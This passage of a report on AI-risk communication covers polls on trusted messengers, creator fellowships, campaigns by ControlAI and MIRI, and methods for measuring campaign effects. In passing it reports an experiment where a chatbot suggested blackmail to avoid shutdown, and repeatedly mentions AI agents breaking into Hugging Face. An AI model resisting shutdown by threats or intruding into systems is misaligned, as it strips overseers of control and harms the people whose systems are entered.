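Scientists also did well in a survey of 2,000 adults from autumn 2025. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 69% named AI researchers or international bodies among the sources they would trust most for guidance on AI safety. That figure combines university researchers, researchers at non-profits and international bodies, so it can't be attributed to any one of the three. The institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, but a result that favours scientists would not be surprising from any pollster.

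In the full results of Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), one in five adults trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety. The share was 35% among people who had never used AI, 31% among Republican women and 29% among people in rural areas. It was also 30% among people who were very concerned about AI's long-term impact. This is inconvenient for campaigners, because some of the people most ready to hear a warning are also among the least willing to take guidance from anyone.

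Both polls asked whom people would trust to make decisions or give guidance, not whose warnings they would believe. A person might believe an oil executive who says his refinery is leaking, but still not trust him to write environmental law.

To measure who is believed, researchers can give people the same warning under different names. Researchers did something similar in 2025, randomly showing 2,142 Americans either positive or negative information about AI's environmental impact from either a scientist or a journalist. There still seems to be no such experiment on warnings about loss of human control.

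### Scientists and company heads

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio have as much credibility on AI as anyone, because they helped develop methods that underlie modern systems. Hinton also left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. Their background equips them to explain how AI systems learn and why developers cannot fully predict what the systems will do, but it gives them no special knowledge of labour law or arms control. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with both of them, considers the fears overblown, so listeners cannot decide whom to believe on credentials alone.

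Democrats, Republicans and independents saw similar risks in AI but differed in how far they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind, according to an October 2025 survey of 2,519 adults reported in *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026). Scientists have no more authority than anyone else on the public's values, which respondents thought should be the focus of 42% of the debate on AI policy, on average, compared with 57% for science.

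People who trust science also tend to like AI. Eom and colleagues grouped respondents by how much authority they gave to science as an institution. In the highest group, 75% supported research involving AI and 37% expected large benefits for society, compared with 50% and 18% in the lowest. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) describes earlier research in which people who trusted AI scientists were more supportive of developing AI. This makes sense, because most AI scientists build AI and few warn about it. It may also help Hinton and Bengio, since many of the people most inclined to listen to them do not yet share their worries.

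Company heads know what new systems can do months before the public, and they can order a delay themselves, as Dario Amodei did at Anthropic. But they have an obvious conflict of interest. *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (Lahiri, 2026) reports a poll by CNBC and Generation Lab on whether people trusted nine technology leaders to act responsibly. Majorities distrusted all nine, from Satya Nadella of Microsoft (65%) to Alex Karp of the data company Palantir (81%). The 1,088 respondents were all between 18 and 34, according to TechSpot, so older adults may be less distrustful.

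In a poll of young adults published in August, about 75% distrusted Amodei, roughly the same share as distrusted Sundar Pichai of Google, who has said much less about catastrophe. So Amodei's years of warnings had not visibly made young adults trust him more, although the poll came out before he called for a slowdown. Common Dreams reports that he has said Americans "always suspect that we are cooking up some new way to screw them over".

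A warning can persuade people even when they distrust the speaker. Walster, Aronson and Abrahams (1966) found that even a convicted criminal could be persuasive when he argued for giving prosecutors more power, because this went against his own interest. A chief executive who asks for limits on his own company should be more persuasive for the same reason, provided that listeners don't suspect a hidden advantage.

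Who is believed also depends on party. In the dial tests by Engagious, warnings from company heads persuaded liberals but not conservatives. Yet Republicans are more likely than Democrats to trust most AI companies. Axios (2026) reports that OpenAI's reputation score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and is now 12 points higher. A possible explanation for both results is that many Republicans admire OpenAI as a successful business, which gives them no reason to want it to slow down.

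People who use AI heavily may trust AI executives more than other people do. When asked whose judgment on AI regulation they would trust more, 34% of all adults in the Morning Consult poll chose their member of Congress and 26% chose an AI company's chief executive. Among those who use AI several times a day, 44% chose the chief executive and 34% chose the member of Congress.

### Former employees and authors

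An employee who resigns can describe a company from the inside and has usually given something up to do so. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected the refusal to cost him shares that made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped the condition. Even listeners who could not assess his forecasts could see that he was not making them for money.

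But former employees' inside knowledge goes out of date within months in this industry, and confidentiality agreements can stop them from showing any documents. The employer can portray them as bitter, and a resignation usually makes the news only once. None of these polls asked about trust in people who had quit. The best evidence that former employees can be effective is still the alarm in Congress after Jacob Coxon left Anthropic.

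Authors can set out a whole argument and answer objections. Eliezer Yudkowsky has no university degree, and his standing comes from more than two decades of writing about the dangers of AI. His writing has reached people far outside the field, including John Sherman, a television and video producer from Baltimore. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that Sherman "didn't know anything about AI" until he came across an article by Yudkowsky in *Time* in 2023. Sherman now runs an organisation that warns the public about extinction from AI.

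Most authors mainly reach people who chose to read about AI risk. Kestin and Soares surveyed audience members at a Harvard event on Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Before the event, 93% already agreed that reducing existential risk from AI should be a global priority, and 96% agreed afterwards. Critics can also say that an author is trying to sell a book.

### Politicians and religious leaders

Elected politicians have a relationship with voters, long practice in speaking to them and the power to propose laws. Most lack credibility on AI, so they have to rely on people who have it. In February 2026, according to Transformer, Bernie Sanders met Yudkowsky and Soares at the Berkeley offices of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Soares leads. Seven months later Sanders introduced his bill to ban superintelligence. He had campaigned against the power of billionaires for decades, so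 the meeting probably gave him arguments more than a motive.

A politician's party affects how people receive the message. When Sanders calls for a ban, many Republicans will take it as a cue to oppose one. Low trust in Congress may be less of a problem, because Americans have long rated their own representative more highly than Congress as a whole.

Religious leaders speak every week to people who may never read technology news. They can speak with some authority about the purpose of work and human dignity, and they have no AI product to sell, but they know no more about the technology than most of their listeners. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* covers the October 2025 statement, whose signatories included Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who advises the Pope on AI.

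There is little evidence on how much people trust religious leaders on AI. The quotation from Pope Leo that did best in the Institute for Family Studies' test was presented without his name, so the result shows that his words appealed to voters but not whether his name would have helped.

### Journalists and creators

Journalists know how to check a claim, find people who can confirm it and explain it in plain words by a deadline. They can also present many accounts together, as Mills did in the November article on fears inside Anthropic and OpenAI, while a departing employee can offer only their own. Bryson Gillette lists independent technology journalists among the most trusted sources of guidance on AI safety, along with researchers and international bodies.

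Independence matters because money can undermine a journalist as easily as a scientist. *Transformer*, a publication about AI and politics, disclosed in its article on the superintelligence statement that its publisher receives money from the Future of Life Institute, which organised the statement. Readers who know about such a connection can allow for it, but those who see only the headline in a social media post are less likely to know.

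Creators have often spent years building a relationship with their viewers and know how to hold their attention. They usually depend on other people for the facts, have no editor to catch mistakes, and earn more when a video is dramatic. Michaël Trazzi, who makes videos about AI, organised a protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026. Transformer estimated that between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people came. The turnout is evidence that a creator can get people to act, but not yet in large numbers.

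Social media was among the top sources of information about AI in Bryson Gillette's survey, along with traditional news and science communicators. This measures what people see, not what they believe. There is no good polling on trust in creators who cover AI.

### Professionals from outside the field

Sherman's decades in television gave him a feel for what an ordinary household notices. He explains how he would build a movement by starting with an imagined family in Ohio, which a researcher would be less likely to do. The father is uneasy about AI at work, a data centre is going up behind the local school, the teenager spends hours on ChatGPT, and the daughter at college wants to drop out and work in construction.

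The Center for AI Safety hired Sherman as its director of public engagement but parted ways with him just over two weeks later, Transformer reports. Clips had surfaced in which he told podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He said he regretted the wording and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut the race down. A remark that may gain a podcast host listeners can destroy the credibility of a research organisation that briefs governments. A host who joins such an organisation has to learn new limits, and the employer should listen to old episodes before making an offer.

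Polls do not cover communications professionals, probably because the public seldom knows who they are. Most of their work appears under another person's name, so its success depends partly on how much people trust that person.

### Does a narrow circle of messengers limit the audience?

The crowd at Trazzi's protest was mostly men and nearly all white, and Transformer argues that the whole field has this problem. Its warnings come from a small group of technical people who mainly talk to one another. Some insiders agree. In a survey of 17 prominent AI safety experts on the community's mistakes, the main complaints were that its arguments were too theoretical and that it was too insular. Eileen Yam, who studies public opinion at the Pew Research Center, told 80,000 Hours that much of the debate happens in elite circles, while about half of American adults have no college degree.

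One version of the criticism is that people look at who is worried and conclude that the issue is not for people like them. If so, women should be less concerned than men, because most of the prominent voices are male. Rethink Priorities replied that women in its surveys were more likely than men to support a pause in AI development, to support regulation and to expect harm from AI. Transformer itself cites a Seismic report in which women were more than twice as concerned about AI as men.

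The reply is a strong argument against the claim that male messengers have left women unconcerned. The messenger could still matter, because women may worry more for other reasons, such as the kinds of jobs they hold, and might worry even more if they heard the case from different people. San Francisco researchers also differ from everyone else in ways other than gender. Rethink Priorities agreed that an experiment with different messengers would be interesting and said it would be fairly easy to run.

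Alex McCoy, of the advocacy group Humans First, is more concerned with action than opinion. He thinks a movement should put the people most affected at its centre because they will fight the hardest. Akshyae Singh, who grew up in India, adds that a group without people like him cannot know what would benefit them. Surveys of attitudes can't settle either point, since agreeing with a statement in a poll takes no effort.

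The commentator Anton Leicht considers expert credibility and the public's general support for regulation to be the AI safety community's greatest strengths, and fears that a badly run popular movement could ruin both. But a wider range of messengers need not make the message less accurate. A nurse, for example, can explain accurately how AI agents broke into Hugging Face if someone has given her a reliable account.

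### Where communicators come from

In 2025 the head of a small Washington advocacy group counted the people working on AI governance in the United States. He went through organisations' public websites and LinkedIn profiles and sorted staff by job title. He classed "researcher", "fellow" and "policy analyst" as research, and "government relations associate" and "communications director" as advocacy. He split managers and support staff between the two. He found 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or 3.6 researchers for each advocate.

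Some researchers also talk to policymakers, so he adjusted for this. If all researchers spent a tenth of their time doing so and were half as effective per hour as a professional, the ratio would still be almost three to one. He left out his own ten staff, who were about to lose their jobs because major donors had refused to fund the group. Adding all ten to the advocates in his original count would make the ratio 3.1 to one.

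The ratio is still roughly three to one after these changes, but the count has other weaknesses. He did not publish the list of names, so nobody can easily check how he sorted them, and he had a clear interest in finding a shortage of advocates. The count also predates the political groups that spent heavily on the 2026 elections.

The ratio of researchers to advocates may not be a mistake. He compared research to surveying and advocacy to carpentry. One surveyor can help a thousand carpenters, but five surveyors with one carpenter will build very few houses. The comparison assumes that good proposals already exist and only need advocates. If nobody knows which law would make advanced AI safe, more advocates could get the wrong law passed sooner.

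His account of the skills involved is more convincing. A full-time advocate gives the same short pitch many times, watches how politicians react and improves it. Someone who pitches only a few times a year never gets that practice, and the quiet concentration that suits a researcher is poor preparation for meeting strangers all day. He suggested that researchers who believe they influence policy ask themselves which officials they spoke to this month and whether any of them promised to do something differently.

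The Frame Fellowship in San Francisco was set up to find people who could win trust outside the AI safety community. One of its founders had turned down a well-paid consulting job after reading *AI 2027*. Sherman's story is similar, and both suggest that warnings that seemed to have little effect on the general public can still lead some people to give warnings of their own.

The fellowship chose 11 creators from more than 150 applicants for its first round, which ran from January to March 2026. The applicants included established YouTubers and TikTokers as well as people with backgrounds in law, journalism and defence. The founders looked for people who already understood a particular audience. The fellows lived in San Francisco for eight weeks. They received money and studio space, met researchers, and got advice from experienced creators such as Rob Miles, whose videos explain AI safety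 research.

The fellowship therefore recruits people who have an audience, or the skill to find one, and tries to teach them the subject. Fellows said that eight weeks was too short. Afterwards, 60% of them received funding or contracts, some from campaign groups such as the Future of Life Institute and ControlAI. This income lets them keep working, but it could weaken the independence that makes an audience trust them. The founders have reported how many people watched the fellows' videos, but not whether viewers trusted the fellows more than they would have trusted a researcher.

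Research organisations have also started to employ communicators directly. Petr Lebedev, for example, works at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems. A staff communicator can check a script with the person who ran the experiment, which a freelance creator may be unable to do. The disadvantage is that the audience hears from an employee of an organisation with a position to defend. Frame plans to place some of its fellows in similar jobs.

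Journalists can learn about AI through the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes *Transformer*. The center trains early-career reporters and pays for them to work in established newsrooms, where experienced editors check their reporting. Most creators never get that combination of training and editing. But the reporters can face the same questions about donors as *Transformer*.

### An AI counterpart to Climate Outreach

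All these programmes train people who want to make AI their subject. A communications professional with more than ten years in climate work has proposed training people the public already trusts who have other jobs. The proposal is modelled on Climate Outreach, a British charity.

Climate Outreach surveys the public and groups people by their values instead of by age or income. Its first such study, *Britain Talks Climate*, surveyed 10,385 people, and the charity now divides the public into seven groups. For each group, it finds out which language people respond to and whom they trust to use it. It publishes the results as a free toolkit and trains messengers. Because it does not campaign for a party, bodies from local councils to the UN's climate science panel have used its work.

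An AI version could start cheaply by asking the same seven groups about AI. *Public Voices in AI*, a survey of 3,513 UK residents by the Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing Institutes, could provide much of the information it needs about British attitudes. The project would then test messages on each group, identify trusted messengers, and train doctors, scientists, clergy and other professionals to speak to sceptical adults who are not looking for information about AI.

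Nobody seems to offer the whole field an open toolkit together with training for messengers who are not AI experts, though parts of this already exist. Trippenbach and colleagues sorted people in five countries into segments and identified two, the "Tech-Positive Urbanites" and the "World Guardians", as the most receptive and most likely to take civic action. But they aimed to mobilise the people who were easiest to reach.

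The Morning Consult poll is weak evidence that such messengers could work. Respondents trusted doctors over AI by 63% to 16% and close friends and family over AI by 61% to 16%, but Congress over AI by only 45% to 24%. This shows that people value what doctors and friends tell them, but not that they would believe a doctor about superintelligence.

The proposal's author presents Climate Outreach as proof that the model works. The wide use of the charity's toolkits is good evidence that organisations want them, but it does not show that they changed anyone's mind. The author expects only modest changes in opinion, and commenters doubted whether public engagement was what AI safety most lacked. One suggested starting with policy audiences and professional groups.

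Neutrality would also be harder to maintain. Climate Outreach can rely on a scientific consensus that human activity is warming the planet, whereas Hinton and LeCun disagree about whether the main danger of AI exists. A doctor who repeats a confident script on a disputed question risks losing her patients' trust, which she needs for other things. The training would have to cover what experts dispute as well as what they agree on.

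The author has since posted progress on the idea online under the name Common Signals. A sensible first step would be to show people the same short warning from a doctor, a scientist, a pastor and a company head before training any of them.

### Which background suits which task

Technical testimony should come from a scientist or a recent insider, preferably one with no shares in an AI company. Getting a bill through a committee requires someone who has worked in politics, because a scientist cannot quickly learn to predict how members will vote, whereas a lobbyist can phone a scientist to check a claim. An insider who wants to expose something a company would like to keep quiet usually needs a journalist who can confirm the story.

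A film or video series for people who have never thought about AI should start with a producer or creator and have a researcher check the script. A local pastor or doctor with an accurate account of a real incident may be a better messenger for conservatives who were unmoved by famous executives' warnings, though this is an untested guess. Company heads are best placed to announce what their own companies will do, since they can be held to it.

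People can enter the field without acquiring all three assets. A television producer will probably contribute more by making Bengio's next interview clearer than by studying machine learning for two years, and a machine learning researcher can help by answering a creator's questions on the day a story breaks.

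## How do campaigns reach people, and how is success measured?

A campaign with a good message and a trusted speaker still has to reach people. It can persuade an editor to cover it, buy advertising, pay creators who already have an audience, build its own channel, make a film or approach legislators directly. Campaigners measure success differently for each route, so it is hard to say whether a million video views are worth more than a hundred signatures from members of parliament.

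### Press and advertising

News coverage is free, but campaigners have little control over it. A press officer offers reporters something new, such as a poll or a witness, and the editor decides whether it is news and who else to quote. An opinion article lets campaigners make the whole case in their own words, though editors usually want it to relate to the week's events.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. A week later, Andrea Miotti used the resignation to argue that slowing AI down would not be enough. Miotti founded ControlAI, a British non-profit that wants governments to ban superintelligence. His article, *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, appeared on the website of the British radio station LBC and promoted a bill then before the British Parliament that would impose such a ban.

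Advertisers control their message, but the people who see it were usually there for something else. In November 2026 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) launched an advertising campaign, Do Not Accept, with a video for cinemas and plans for outdoor advertising in New York. Its theme is consent. MIRI's chief executive said that "the public never agreed to the risks" of superintelligence and that people should be able to refuse them.

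In *rcc's Shortform*, LessWrong forum user rcc (2026) welcomed the spending but doubted that the video would convince anyone new to the subject. The video states that superintelligence threatens everything we love without explaining why, and neither it nor the website defines "superintelligence". Most people already think human extinction would be bad, but they lack a reason to connect it with AI and would have to visit the website to find one.

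Other users defended the video. One argued that many people respond better to emotion first and arguments later, and that films such as *The Terminator* have already made the connection for them. Another thought any advertising was better than none, because having none suggests that few people really care. Neither side had data from viewers, but the dial tests by Engagious give rcc some support. The message that worked on conservatives in those tests was an account of the Hugging Face break-in, which could fit into a short advertisement.

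### Sponsored videos and creators' own channels

Campaign groups often have a very small audience of their own. The videos on ControlAI's YouTube channel received just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and early 2026, according to *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, The Philadelphia Inquirer's reprint of a Washington Post report from April 2026. One video that ControlAI paid another channel to make got 1.6 million views, and an episode of the popular science show SciShow that it sponsored got 1.8 million.

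In a sponsorship, the campaign pays a creator to reach their audience, and the creator makes the video in their own style. The creator doesn't necessarily agree with the campaign. Hank Green, who made the SciShow episode, says he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us".

*Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"* (Abramovitch and Chen, 2025) compares what AI channels achieve for their money. In the comments, Drew Spartz, who runs the AI channel Species, wrote that sponsoring a long video that gets a million views typically costs roughly $30,000 to $70,000, or three to seven cents a view. A view of a short video is worth ten to a hundred times less to sponsors, because short videos rarely lead people to buy or join anything. The Future of Life Institute also pays creators. It had funded 30 projects by April 2026, and its application form gave a planned budget of $100,000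 a month.

Creators with their own channels can reach the same people repeatedly, but they depend on YouTube to recommend their videos. Spartz made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's research paper. It then got 10 million views. Changing one word in the title made this large difference, so a view count can reflect the appeal of the title as much as that of the video.

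### Frame and Plz Don't Kill Us

The 11 creators in the first round of the Frame Fellowship published more than 260 pieces in eight weeks and reached an estimated 7 million views, according to its founder. They averaged about 24 pieces each and 27,000 views per piece. Only 60% of their output had to be about AI's effects on society, The Philadelphia Inquirer reports, so some of the views may have been of videos on other subjects. Some fellows also organised protests or built tools for contacting policymakers.

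The founder's main lesson was to focus on inputs, such as making more videos and getting feedback faster, and to expect results to follow. This is sensible advice for someone learning to make videos, but it gives donors little basis for judging the programme.

A bootcamp in Berkeley in July 2026 emphasized quantity even more. Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us* describes how nearly 60 creators, many of them beginners, lived rent-free at a conference centre for the month, with MIRI paying part of the cost. In return, they had to post a video of at least 15 seconds every day, and anyone who missed a day had to leave. If all of them had stayed the whole month, they would have made about 1,800 videos.

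The videos did not have to mention AI. The organisers wanted creators to win the trust of their audiences, and the creators might later choose to tell those audiences about the risks. Avalon Warren, who has 1.3 million followers and mostly posted about hair, make-up and fashion, did so during the bootcamp with a video about the Hugging Face break-in.

One organiser, a MIRI employee who goes by keltan, hoped the bootcamp would get more views per dollar than advertising would. Abramovitch and Chen estimate that YouTube advertising costs about three cents a view, so the bootcamp would need about 33 million views for every million dollars it spent to match that. The organisers had not yet done a full review when Transformer published its article.

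The bootcamp's most popular videos are a good argument against that target. The most viewed video on its feed was a joke about a woman who had texted her ex-boyfriend. Another, by the science communicator Avisha NessAiver, debunked false claims about how much water data centres use and got more than 6 million views. At three cents a view, it was worth about $180,000 of advertising. Yet if it changed anyone's mind, it probably made them less worried about AI. It may still have earned NessAiver a reputation for accuracy that would make people more likely to believe a later warning from him, but view counts don't measure that either.

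### Films

A longer film gives people time to follow an argument, but it takes months to make and may find no audience. The trailer for *The AI Doc*, a documentary about the threat of superhuman AI, had 5.8 million views on YouTube by April 2026. Those views show interest in the film, but not how many people watched it.

80,000 Hours has published unusually full accounts for two online films it released in 2025. One tells the story of the *AI 2027* scenario, and the other, known as *MechaHitler*, is about the misbehaviour of Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot. The last two rows of the table are derived from the others.

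| | *AI 2027* | *MechaHitler* |
|---|---|---|
| Cost, including staff time | about $160,000 | about $174,000 |
| Views by December 2025 | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Hours watched | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| Minutes watched per view | 9.4 | 9.3 |
| Minutes watched per dollar | 525 | 144 |

The same team spent about the same amount on each film, but the scenario film got more than three times as many minutes per dollar. 80,000 Hours had expected it to get only 15,000 to 50,000 views. Results are so unpredictable that one film's cost per minute poorly predicts the next film's. The team also promoted the scenario film in a newsletter to 500,000 people, which a new channel could not have done.

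### Direct contact with legislators

ControlAI works mainly by briefing politicians directly, so it does not need a large audience. Its staff write to politicians they have never met and ask for a meeting, where they explain why superintelligence could cause human extinction and ask for a signature on a short statement. ControlAI's *What we learned from briefing 70 lawmakers on the threat* covers the first months of this work, up to May 2025. One adviser, usually with a colleague, briefed more than 70 lawmakers, about a third each from the House of Commons, the House of Lords and the combined Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

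*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, by lgonza, reports that ControlAI had 125 signatures from politicians by May 2026. About three full-time advisers collected them in 16 months, starting with no contacts in Parliament. Of the politicians who did not already support the campaign when they met ControlAI, 48.5% signed. The figures come partly from ControlAI, and lgonza discloses belonging to a group that works with it.

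That is a high success rate, but politicians who agree to a meeting about human extinction are probably more open to the idea than those who ignore the email. The statement is also milder than ControlAI's aim. Its signatories call superintelligence a danger to national and global security, but ask only that Britain keep "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". Members of the governing party could sign it without opposing their government.

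A harder test came in September 2026, when the MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence. ControlAI had drafted the bill, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it. The milder statement had 125 signatories, 93 of whom sit at Westminster, so support there for an outright ban was not much lower. But the government said a ban was not the right approach, and a bill from an ordinary member rarely becomes law without the government's help.

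ControlAI has had far less access to the ministers who make such decisions. By lgonza's count, ministers held at least 530 recorded meetings about AI with the industry and its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI.

Emails from the public seem to have contributed only a few of the signatures. ControlAI (2026) reports that more than 30,000 people in Britain and the United States had used its tools to send over 160,000 messages to legislators by January 2026. British supporters had sent more than 10,000 emails by May, and lgonza estimates that these directly produced five to ten signatures, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails.

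ControlAI's web page *Superintelligent AI* gives the public more credit, attributing lawmakers' support for the campaign partly to "thousands of messages from people like you". Both accounts could be right if the emails made politicians more willing to accept a meeting, but neither includes evidence that they did.

### From views to votes

ControlAI has collected signatures quickly compared with The Big Ask, one of the most successful campaigns in recent British politics. The environmental group Friends of the Earth started The Big Ask in 2005 to demand a climate law, and 412 MPs eventually signed a motion in support. Based on Lgonza's figures for time and staff, ControlAI gained about 31 signatures a year per adviser, and Friends of the Earth gained between 6 and 12 per employee working on Parliament. The signatures were not equivalent, though, because the Friends of the Earth motion committed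 MPs to very little. The Big Ask also led to the Climate Change Act of 2008, while ControlAI has not yet changed a law.

The usual measures of a campaign form a ladder, and those nearer the top are closer to a political decision.

| Measure | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Views | 7 million for Frame's first fellows | Whether people kept watching |
| Minutes watched | 84 million for the *AI 2027* film | Whether they believed it |
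| Belief change | 22% of readers, in surveys by the Existential Risk Observatory | Whether they came to care more |
| Sign-ups | More than 200,000 people on ControlAI's mailing list | Whether they did anything else |
| Messages to representatives | 160,000 through ControlAI's tools | Whether any legislator changed position |
| Legislators' votes | The Climate Change Act, after The Big Ask | Whether the campaign caused them |

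People drop out quickly even at early steps, such as finishing a video or following its creator. Michaël Trazzi reported that his most popular TikTok clip about AI had 1.4 million views. About 217,000 people watched it to the end, and 11,000 started following him.

Views can also come from advertising. Trazzi pointed out that some AI podcasts buy views this way, and suggested checking the number of likes. A video with 20,000 views and only 50 likes probably got most of its views from ads. Paying to promote a good video can be sensible, but people who see it as an ad did not choose it and are likely to be less interested.

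A video with fewer views can lead to more messages to representatives. The animated channel Siliconversations devoted a video to asking viewers to email their representatives about AI. It had about 80,000 views and led to about 2,000 emails, or one for every 40 views. Trazzi, who had talked to ControlAI's staff, says ControlAI also worked with Rational Animations, a much larger channel, on a video that got far more views but led to fewer emails. He thinks Siliconversations did better because the request was the point of the video rather than a link below it. However, the larger video may have introduced more people to the subject, and some of them might act later without anyone connecting it to the video.

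Changes in belief are harder to count because they require surveying the audience. The Existential Risk Observatory, which mainly places articles in newspapers and magazines, surveys people who have read them. On average, 22% changed their minds about whether AI is an existential risk and still held their new view later. The group multiplies such rates by audience size and claims to have convinced 1.8 million people.

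Its founder admits that the audience estimate may be too high, since it comes mostly from circulation figures. Survey participants read the article because someone asked them to, but many people who buy a newspaper skip it. A fair count should also subtract readers who become less worried, as some did in AI Impacts' main poll.

### Quality-adjusted viewer minutes

Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen wanted to compare AI channels on YouTube in the way that GiveWell, a charity evaluator, compares health charities. They started with minutes watched and then weighted each minute by who was watching and what the video told them:

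quality-adjusted viewer minutes = views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

Qa, the quality of the audience, is 1 for a person picked at random from the world and higher for someone with more influence or more relevant talent. Abramovitch suggests it might be as high as a billion for an audience consisting only of the American president. On that scale, Reagan's viewing of *The Day After* mattered more than that of the other 80 to 100 million people who saw it combined, unless their average Qa was above ten.

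Qf measures how well the video gets an important message across, compared with an average video by the YouTuber Robert Miles. Qm measures how closely the message matches what the person doing the calculation wants to say, on a scale from −1 (the exact opposite) to 1 (a perfect match).

For Miles's own channel, Abramovitch and Chen estimated 31.6 million minutes watched at a cost of $1 million, and set Qa at 12. His Qf is 1 by definition. With Qm also at 1, the calculation is:

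31.6 million × 12 × 1 × 1 ÷ $1 million = 379 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar

By comparison, they estimate that a dollar of YouTube advertising buys about eight unadjusted minutes. A 30-second advertisement during the 2025 Super Bowl, which cost $8 million and reached 120 million people, bought about the same number per dollar.

Miles then corrected the inputs. His channel's watch time was 46.4 million minutes, and videos he had made for another channel, Computerphile, added an estimated 97.3 million. He had received only about $300,000 in grants. With those numbers, the result rises to about 5,700 minutes per dollar, 15 times the original. Chen replied that the $1 million was meant to include the value of Miles's unpaid work, which seems right, since someone else might not be able to work for free. With the original cost and only the 46.4 million minutes from Miles's own channel, the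 result is 557 minutes per dollar. The estimate can therefore change more than tenfold without any change to the weights.

The weights matter even more when comparing two creators. Michael Dickens, a commenter, ranked the same channels by views per dollar, and Trazzi's TikTok clips came first. The table compares those clips with Miles's videos, using Trazzi's corrected minutes and the original estimates for Miles.

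| Measure | Robert Miles | Michaël Trazzi's TikTok clips |
|---|---|---|
| Views per dollar | 7 | 217 |
| Minutes per dollar | 32 | 160 |
| Quality-adjusted minutes per dollar | 379 | 16 |

Trazzi's clips have far more views and minutes watched than Miles's, but Miles scores far higher after the adjustment because Abramovitch gave a minute of Miles's videos 120 times the weight of a minute of Trazzi's clips. Trazzi argued that his clips should get ten times more weight, which would raise his score to 160, still below Miles's.

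Abramovitch based Miles's high audience weight on an informal survey of about 50 people, most of whom he met at two social venues. He asked them to name AI safety YouTubers, and all named Miles first. Three said they worked in AI safety because of Miles's videos. This is evidence of influence, but the people surveyed were unusually likely to know the field, and Miles had been making AI safety videos for longer than anyone else. The measure therefore favours creators who recruit researchers over those who reach the general public. A donor who wants more voters to care about AI would need different weights.

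Dickens also objected to treating all minutes alike, since the first minute someone hears about AI risk probably matters much more than the hundredth. Abramovitch replied that people rarely act because of a one-minute video. He would rather have five or six million people watch for an hour than 100 million watch for two minutes. Another commenter preferred the short videos because they might lead YouTube or TikTok to recommend more on the subject to people who had never heard of it.

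Chen disclosed in a note on *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, another version of the estimate, that his organisation, Manifund, funds AI videos and might start a fellowship for creators. He later co-founded Frame. Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* also uses the figures for promotion, advertising about 120 viewer minutes per dollar as "an opportunity for attention arbitrage".

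Paying for people's attention is worthwhile only if it leads to something else. 80,000 Hours guesses that an hour of watching its films is worth between a third and a three-hundredth as much as an hour of reading its website. The *AI 2027* film cost 11 cents per hour watched, so by that estimate the equivalent of an hour of reading cost between 33 cents and $33. The team says it lacks good data on who watches or whether they behave differently afterwards.

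### How to test whether a campaign worked

None of these measures shows what would have happened without the campaign. AI rose as a priority for Americans in September 2026 after Coxon's resignation, and any group that had bought advertising that month could have claimed credit for the rise. To separate a campaign's effect from that of the news, researchers can run the campaign in some randomly chosen regions and not in others.

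Cinema and outdoor advertisements suit this design because they stay in one place. Suppose MIRI chose 40 American cities and matched them in pairs by size, voting record and opposition to data centres. In each pair, a coin toss would decide which city got the advertisements. National news would reach both cities alike. Two months later, a polling firm would ask 500 residents of each city to name the most important issues facing the country, without mentioning AI or the campaign. The comparison should include everyone interviewed, not just those who remember the advertisements, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to remember them.

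Such a test has to be large. If a fifth of residents see the advertisements, and the share of them who put AI among their top three issues rises from 5% to 10%, the city's average rises by only one percentage point. With 10,000 interviews in each group of cities, chance alone could easily produce a gap of 0.6 points. The real figure would be larger, perhaps twice as large, because people in the same city tend to resemble one another. Interviewing residents before the campaign as well would reduce this error somewhat. Because 20,000 interviews could cost more than a small campaign, donors might do better to pay for one large test than for several that are too small to detect an effect.

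A second survey after six months would show whether the effect lasted. The researchers could also compare how many messages each city's residents sent to their representatives, since people have to enter where they live when they use an online tool to find their representative. A campaign can pay to promote a video only in some regions, although its creator cannot confine the video itself to 20 cities.

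ControlAI could run a cheaper experiment on legislators. Three advisers cannot brief everyone at once, so they could invite a random half of the members they have not yet approached. After six months, they would compare the two halves on actions any member can take unprompted, such as asking questions about AI in Parliament or voting for an amendment. Signatures would be a poor measure, because ControlAI would have asked only one half to sign. The invited half should include members who ignored the email, because counting only those willing to meet would make the briefings look more effective than they were. Members talk to one another, so some of the effect would spread to the uninvited half, and the experiment would probably underestimate what the briefings achieve.

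## Whose interests do stories about AI risk serve?

Most campaigns about AI risk have funders, and some of the people who warn about AI also sell it. Critics accuse these sellers of talking about extinction to advertise their products or to distract the public from harms that AI already causes. Some critics suspect that hidden donors organise all the warnings. Campaigners make similar accusations against companies and investors who downplay the dangers.

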